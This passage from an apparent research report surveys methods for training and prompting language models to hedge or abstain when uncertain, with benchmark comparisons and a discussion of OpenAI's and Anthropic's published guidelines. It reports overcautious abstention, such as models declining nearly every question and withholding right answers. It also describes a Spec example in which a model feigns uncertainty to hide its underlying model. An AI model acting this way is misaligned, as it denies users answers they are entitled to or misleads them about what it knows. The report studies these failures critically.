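Researchers can also write the uncertainty into the training examples. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested an early method of this kind, R-Tuning, on LLaMA models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. They asked the model each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model can label its own answers as sure or unsure.

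The ratings were scored on how well they placed right answers ahead of wrong ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On unfamiliar subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 77 on each of two datasets, compared with 64 and 67 after ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit was less reliable for smaller models. LLaMA-7B scored 75 on one of the datasets, compared with 78 after ordinary fine-tuning.

A stricter variant replaces the answer with "I don't know" whenever the model can't find it. Wei, Yang and colleagues compared TruthRL with this variant, applying it to questions that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. The resulting Llama model declined 91% of the school mathematics problems and got 2% right, down from 83% before this training. It had apparently learned to abstain on anything that didn't resemble the questions it had seen answered. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that fine-tuning for abstention can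 also leave a model that still makes things up.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning trains a model to choose hedges that match the consistency of its own answers, so it doesn't need to know which answers are correct. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how well each answer agreed with the others. They then added a matching phrase, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% agreement and "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers.

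The table shows results for OLMo 2 13B, scored with the faithfulness measure of Yona and colleagues. The fine-tuning used questions from PopQA only.

| Dataset | Faithfulness, plain prompt | Faithfulness, prompt asking for hedges | Faithfulness after tuning | Right, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 23.6% → 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 44.7% → 41.4% |
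| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 66.1% → 65.7% |

A model that half-hedges every answer can score 0.75, so these scores alone would prove little. But the tuned model varied its hedging, using phrases that ranged from "impossible" to "certain".

That range creates a different problem. On PopQA, 54% of the tuned model's answers included "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*". A reader would take this as a firm denial, but the phrase only marks a guess. An abstention would be clearer. Such a sentence also counts as correct in the accuracy figures if it contains the right name. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that the tuned model can still give wrong answers with high confidence.

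### Following a threshold in the prompt

A model trained with one penalty for wrong answers has one level of caution, so it can't adapt to the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train a more adaptable model by putting a random confidence threshold in each prompt and setting the penalty to match. The resulting model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold.

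According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), the cause may be how the training method normalizes scores. The method subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two responses are wrong and two abstain, a penalty of 1 gives the wrong ones −0.5 after subtraction and −1 after division. A penalty of 9 gives them −4.5 and then, again, −1. The size of the penalty cancels out, so the model never learns what a high threshold means.

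The researchers, most of them at or working with ByteDance, removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, gradually more so during training, to stop the largest penalties from dominating. They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81% on average. The method, RLEC, produced a single model that adjusts its caution, but its accuracy at the 90% threshold still fell short of the target.

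### Prompting alone

Without such training, stating a penalty for wrong answers mostly fails to change how models respond. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got better results with a more elaborate prompt in *I-CALM*. They asked models to state their confidence and told them they would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. They also gave the models five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". When a model abstained, the researchers made it guess anyway, which shows how many right answers it had withheld. The table gives results on PopQA.

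| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| GPT-5 mini | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70% | 33% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 88% |
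| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 96% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 81% |

Simply inviting models to say "I don't know" made Llama 3 8B decline almost every question and GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its right answers. I-CALM avoided both problems, but the models still answered many questions they should have declined. Under the announced points, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when confidence is above 70%, and all three models' answers were right less than 70% of the time on average.

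The models also didn't choose whichever option would maximize their expected score. For GPT-5 mini, raising the announced penalty from 1 to 100 left the share of wrong answers at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered that share to about 29%, although a model maximizing its score with those payoffs would never answer. The prompt seems to work mainly by making abstention sound acceptable.

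No study here compares I-CALM with a trained model, but two of the training studies include prompting tests. Asking OLMo 2 13B to hedge achieved much less than tuning it. When the HotpotQA model trained with the ordinary reward was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with RLCR instead reduced the error to 0.03. Prompting remains useful for closed models, which outsiders can't retrain.

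### Right answers withheld

Every method that makes a model abstain also makes it withhold some answers it would have got right. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that should answer only above 91% confidence must decline many questions it would get right 80% of the time. But models also abstain when their own training rule favours answering. Mohamadi and colleagues took the logic-puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 and asked again whenever it abstained, up to 64 attempts in all. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About four fifths of the additional answers were right, well above the 50% needed for the training rule to favour answering.

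Two methods try to reduce such false abstentions by checking during training which questions the model can currently answer. *KARL* (2026) estimates this from the model's current responses, and lets the model explore what it knows before teaching it when to abstain. *REIN* (2026) penalizes an abstention if at least one of several attempts at the question was right, but a model can pass this test on questions it usually gets wrong. If it has a 10% chance of answering correctly, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will be right, so the penalty could push it back towards guessing.

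### Long answers

Declining a whole request is a poor way to handle uncertainty about part of a long answer. If a model can reliably give nine of the ten facts in a biography, it should give those and leave out or hedge the tenth. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) reports that declining the whole request led to large drops in overall scores. Its method estimates how reliable each piece of information is, then selects which pieces to commit to. Qwen3-14B scored 54.7 on biographies with the full method and 46.5 without the selection step.

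*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to give its confidence in each claim so that it can drop the doubtful ones. This improved the accuracy of claims in biographies by up to 39.9% without reducing recall, so the model wasn't just saying less. Biographies are a favourable case because they consist largely of separate facts. In an explanation of a law, one doubtful premise can affect everything that follows, and dropping it may leave the rest without support. Neither Faithful Uncertainty Tuning nor I-CALM has been shown to work on long answers.

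### Use in deployed models

The training experiments used open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. Meta researchers worked on TruthRL and ByteDance researchers on RLEC, but results on research models don't show how either company trains its chatbots. It is unclear whether any deployed frontier model is cautious because of one of these methods. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA, which could be due to a penalty for errors or to examples of "I don't know" in its instruction tuning.

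## What developers ask for and what their models' differences reveal

AI companies rarely disclose how they train a chatbot to handle doubt, but some publish what they want from it. OpenAI and Anthropic both want a model to sound as sure as it has reason to be, but they don't specify how sure it must be to answer without a hedge. In tests, successive models differ widely in how often they guess, even when they get about the same number of questions right. Differences in knowledge can't explain that variation, and the actual cause is much harder to establish because a company usually changes several things at once.

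### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI often revises its Model Spec. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October it reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

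Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules on style. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a change of tone was intended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

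In the October 2025 version, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) told models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence and to clarify uncertainty "whenever needed". It counted deliberately withholding important information as a kind of lie, which presumably covers hiding a serious doubt. But for questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, it wanted plain answers without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications".

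In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic explicitly asks for calibration. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or missing knowledge when relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. Both companies thus object to unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones.

### A ranking without a threshold

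OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The best response also depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the next. The scores in this table are invented, but every row follows OpenAI's order.

| Right, flat | Right, hedged | No answer | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, flat | Best response at 60% confidence |
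|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 | Hedge |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | −10 | Abstain |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.9 | −1 | Answer flatly |

Suppose a hedged right answer earns $h$, a hedged wrong answer costs $w$ and a flat wrong answer costs $c$. For an answer with a probability $q$ of being right, hedging beats abstaining when

$$q > \frac{w}{h+w}$$

and a flat answer beats a hedged one when

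$$q > \frac{c-w}{(1-h)+(c-w)}$$

With the scores in the top row, a model should hedge when it is between 20% and 80% sure. With those in the middle row, it should abstain below 80%, hedge between 80% and about 94%, and answer flatly above that. With those in the bottom row, it should never hedge, because hedging makes a right answer much less valuable and a wrong one hardly less harmful. A model that hedges most of its answers and one that never hedges could therefore both be following the ranking.

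### Aims and behaviour

Models don't always meet the aims these documents describe. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Reuters story.

OpenAI has also measured how well its models follow the Spec, using 596 short conversations that test 225 of its clauses (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if the median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe note that some improvement over the older models was expected, because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained those models.

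We can learn little about hedging from these results. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, and the overall pass rate combines honesty with everything else, including instruction-following and tone. The model that came first also did the grading. A model that follows the Spec well overall can still make many false statements, as GPT-5 did in giving wrong answers to about half of the AA-Omniscience questions.

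### Announced changes

OpenAI's release notes are more specific about tone. On 3 March 2026, the company announced that GPT-5.3 Instant gave more accurate answers with fewer unnecessary "caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", so it meant to reduce both excessive caution and excessive firmness. It said such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". The change would hardly have shown up in AA-Omniscience, which leaves almost no room for caveats.

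A fair test would give the old and new versions the same ordinary questions and count caveats separately on right and wrong answers. Readers would be better informed if caveats had become rarer only on right answers, but if they had become equally rare on both, the text would be smoother and readers would have lost warnings they needed. Artificial Analysis now runs a separate benchmark of communication style, AA-PersonalityBench, but it doesn't measure correctness, so it couldn't distinguish these two outcomes by itself.

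The GPT-5.3 announcement was OpenAI's third in six weeks about the tone of ChatGPT's Instant models. OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January and "more measured and grounded" on 10 February. It described the January change as an update to the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. A researcher who compared ChatGPT's tone before and after the January change could easily have attributed the difference to new training rather than a few new instructions.

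Announcements about false statements are easier to check. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes the small GPT-5 reasoning model as designed to admit uncertainty much more often than o4-mini. In OpenAI's own SimpleQA results, the GPT-5 model gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers. The March 2026 AA-Omniscience snapshot from Jackson and colleagues shows a smaller change in the same direction. At high effort, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini both got about 24% of the questions right, but the share of wrong answers was 60% for o4-mini and 41% for GPT-5 mini.

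The two sources differ more for the larger models. OpenAI's error rate on FActScore without browsing fell by about 85% from o3 to GPT-5-thinking, but the share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell only from 54% for o3 to 49% for GPT-5. On FActScore a model can choose what to mention, while AA-Omniscience questions require specific facts. An announcement of fewer hallucinations may therefore be accurate even if the model improves little for a particular use.

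### Successive versions on AA-Omniscience

The next table compares successive models on the original question set only, because scores on the new set aren't comparable. Most figures come from the March 2026 snapshot. The hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), published on 23 April. The accuracy of Opus 4.7 is calculated from that rate and its net score of 26 in the April snapshot by Jackson and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same net score in March and April, which suggests the test hadn't changed. The shares of wrong answers and of partial or missing answers are calculated from the published scores.

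| Older → newer model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 55% | 40% → 22% | 4% → 22% | 91% → 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 (both reasoning) | 46% → 46% | 32% → 33% | 22% → 21% | 60% → 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.7 (maximum effort) | 46% → 46% | 33% → 20% | 21% → 35% | 61% → 36% |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 41% → 38% | 49% → 32% | 11% → 30% | 82% → 51% |
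| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 29% → 29% | 64% → 43% | 7% → 28% | 90% → 61% |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) → GPT-5.2 (very high effort) | 38% → 44% | 32% → 45% | 30% → 11% | 51% → 80% |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 (very high effort) | 44% → 57% | 45% → 37% | 11% → 6% | 80% → 86% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each got almost exactly as many questions right as the models they replaced, with far fewer wrong answers. They must have had a usable signal of which answers were doubtful, since abstaining at random would have lost them many right answers. We can't tell from the totals exactly how good the signal was, because the new models may have withheld some answers that their predecessors got right and made up the loss by learning other facts.

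A model's hallucination rate can rise while its wrong answers become rarer, as happened with GPT-5.5. Its rate was 6 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, but it answered so many more questions correctly that it would have given a user fewer false answers to the same questions.

### How reasoning effort can reverse a comparison

In the table, the hallucination rate fell by 29 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, but rose by 28 points at the highest settings tested. Someone who saw only the first result could argue that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 to guess less, and someone who saw only the second could argue the opposite.

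Part of the problem is that the high-effort comparison uses different settings. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61%, much closer to GPT-5.1's rate at high effort. Even with identical labels, the comparison might not be fair, because OpenAI tunes thinking time separately for each model and warns that thinking times aren't directly comparable across models.

Changing a model's reasoning effort can affect its hallucination rate as much as moving to a new version. GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate was 88% at minimal effort, 42% at medium and 54% at high, while its accuracy rose steadily from 18% to 24%. More reasoning made the model much more cautious up to medium effort, then somewhat less cautious at high effort.

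ChatGPT users can't easily hold effort constant. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two of GPT-5.2 Thinking's settings because users preferred faster responses, and accidentally reduced a third, which it restored on 4 February. OpenAI also switches some paying users to GPT-5.4 mini after they reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A person who repeats a test in the app a few weeks later, or after heavy use, may be testing different settings or a different model.

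### Working out why a model changed

Gemini 3.1 Pro is useful for comparing possible causes because it changed so much. It withheld or only partly answered 18 percentage points more of the questions than Gemini 3 Pro did. The two models got almost equal shares right, so a difference in knowledge is not the main cause. A difference in effort is also unlikely to be the main cause, because even at its low effort setting, Gemini 3 Pro withheld or only partly answered 8% of the questions, far below the newer model's 22%.

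A new content filter could also have raised the number of non-answers, but it isn't a plausible explanation for this change. It would have had to block almost a fifth of the questions in a test about subjects such as business and law, and almost all of the blocked questions would have had to be ones the model would have got wrong.

AA-Omniscience used the same wording for both Gemini models, so the wording can't fully explain the difference between them, but the newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, may respond to it differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, which, unlike AA-Omniscience, didn't invite models to admit ignorance. Google may have trained it to follow such invitations more closely without making it much more cautious otherwise. Running both models with and without the invitation would test this.

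A hidden system prompt could have a similar effect. Testers who connect to a model directly usually write their own instructions, but they can't rule out that the company adds others.

The most likely cause is a change in training. Google could have added examples of "I don't know", penalized wrong answers in reinforcement learning, or collected preference judgements from raters who valued honest abstentions. Any of these could produce the same four percentages. Google could also have changed the pretraining, since similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two models share a base model. The scores support the conclusion that Google changed how the model handles missing knowledge, but identifying the method would require Google's records.

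### Comparisons that isolate a cause

Models that share a base model allow a more controlled comparison. Judging by their names, the models in the next table all build on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which Nvidia and Nous Research each trained further in their own way. The figures come from the March snapshot.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
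| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 16% | 58% | 26% | 69% |
| Nous Research's Hermes 4 70B, reasoning off | 18% | 66% | 16% | 80% |
| Nous Research's Hermes 4 70B, reasoning on | 23% | 73% | 4% | 95% |

With reasoning off, the three companies' models knew similar amounts, but they left between 16% and 26% of the questions without a full answer. That difference probably comes from later training rather than pretraining, but the companies may have differed in every part of that training, including example responses, preference data and rewards. Turning on reasoning in Hermes 4 changed its share of partial and missing answers by 12 points, slightly more than the 10-point gap between Nvidia's model and Hermes 4 with reasoning off. A researcher who compared Nvidia's model with Hermes 4 with reasoning on would attribute far too much of the difference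 to the companies' training.

How much a comparison can show depends on what it holds constant.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' chatbots | The questions | Knowledge, all training, system prompt, filters and effort |
| Successive versions from one company | The questions, and perhaps the base model | Any stage of training, system prompt, filters and effort |
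| Different models built on one base model | Pretraining | All later training, and the settings used in the test |
| One model with reasoning on and off | Usually the model's parameters | Reasoning, and sometimes the system prompt |
| One model with two prompts | The model's parameters and settings | The wording |
| One model before and after a single stage of training | Everything before that stage | That stage |

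Only the comparison in the last row directly tests the effect of a particular training stage, as *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* did for reinforcement learning. Leng and colleagues narrowed the cause further by changing only the reward model. Such results make some explanations of a commercial chatbot's behaviour more plausible, but they can't show that its developer used the same reward.

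A model's wording can also mislead readers about what it knows when a developer dictates that wording. In one example from the October 2025 Spec, a company tells the model to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the response OpenAI marked as correct begins "I'm not sure". Someone who sees only the conversation can't tell that this apparent abstention comes from an instruction.

### Settled facts that are politically disputed

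A developer that wants its chatbot to be politically balanced can make it sound unsure of established facts. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI tried to prevent this by treating factual and moral questions differently. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasize the position with the strongest scientific support. If the user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, which the model should clearly call wrong.

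Many political questions combine facts with values. In OpenAI's example answer to a question about raising taxes on the wealthy, opponents argue that this "could discourage investment". The word "could" and the reference to opponents show that people disagree, but not how strong the evidence is or how sure the model is of the claim. This wording is reasonable when the evidence is mixed, but it misleads if a model writes that many scientists believe humans are warming the climate while others disagree, because it presents a settled finding as an open question.

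The Spec leaves some room for that mistake. Under it, models should give each view attention in proportion to both its acceptance and the evidence for it. These usually match, but on a politically disputed fact, much of the public may reject a claim that the evidence firmly supports. OpenAI's rule against false neutrality suggests that evidence should take priority, but its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which nobody disputes. Anthropic's constitution also calls for even-handedness on contested political topics while ruling out false balance where the evidence is clear. Someone still has to decide which questions are settled, and raters who disagree about that could reward opposite answers.

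A model's refusal to discuss a political subject can also look like ignorance. OpenAI gives "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" as an example of a bad response to a question about Tiananmen Square. Firm answers are equally hard to interpret, because a developer may have requested them. The 2025 Spec let a developer instruct a model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction.

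Researchers could test whether a model hedges for balance or out of ignorance by pairing settled facts that are politically disputed with equally well-documented facts that aren't. Suppose a model picks the right option in all 20 attempts at two multiple-choice questions, one on whether vaccines cause autism and one on whether antibiotics kill viruses. If it hedges only on vaccines when it answers in its own words, it isn't hedging from a lack of knowledge. Multiple choice helps because a model that describes both sides may never state the claim, which makes its confidence hard to measure from ordinary answers. The set should also include facts unwelcome to different political camps, since a model that hedges only on facts one side dislikes has a different problem from one that hedges on anything controversial.
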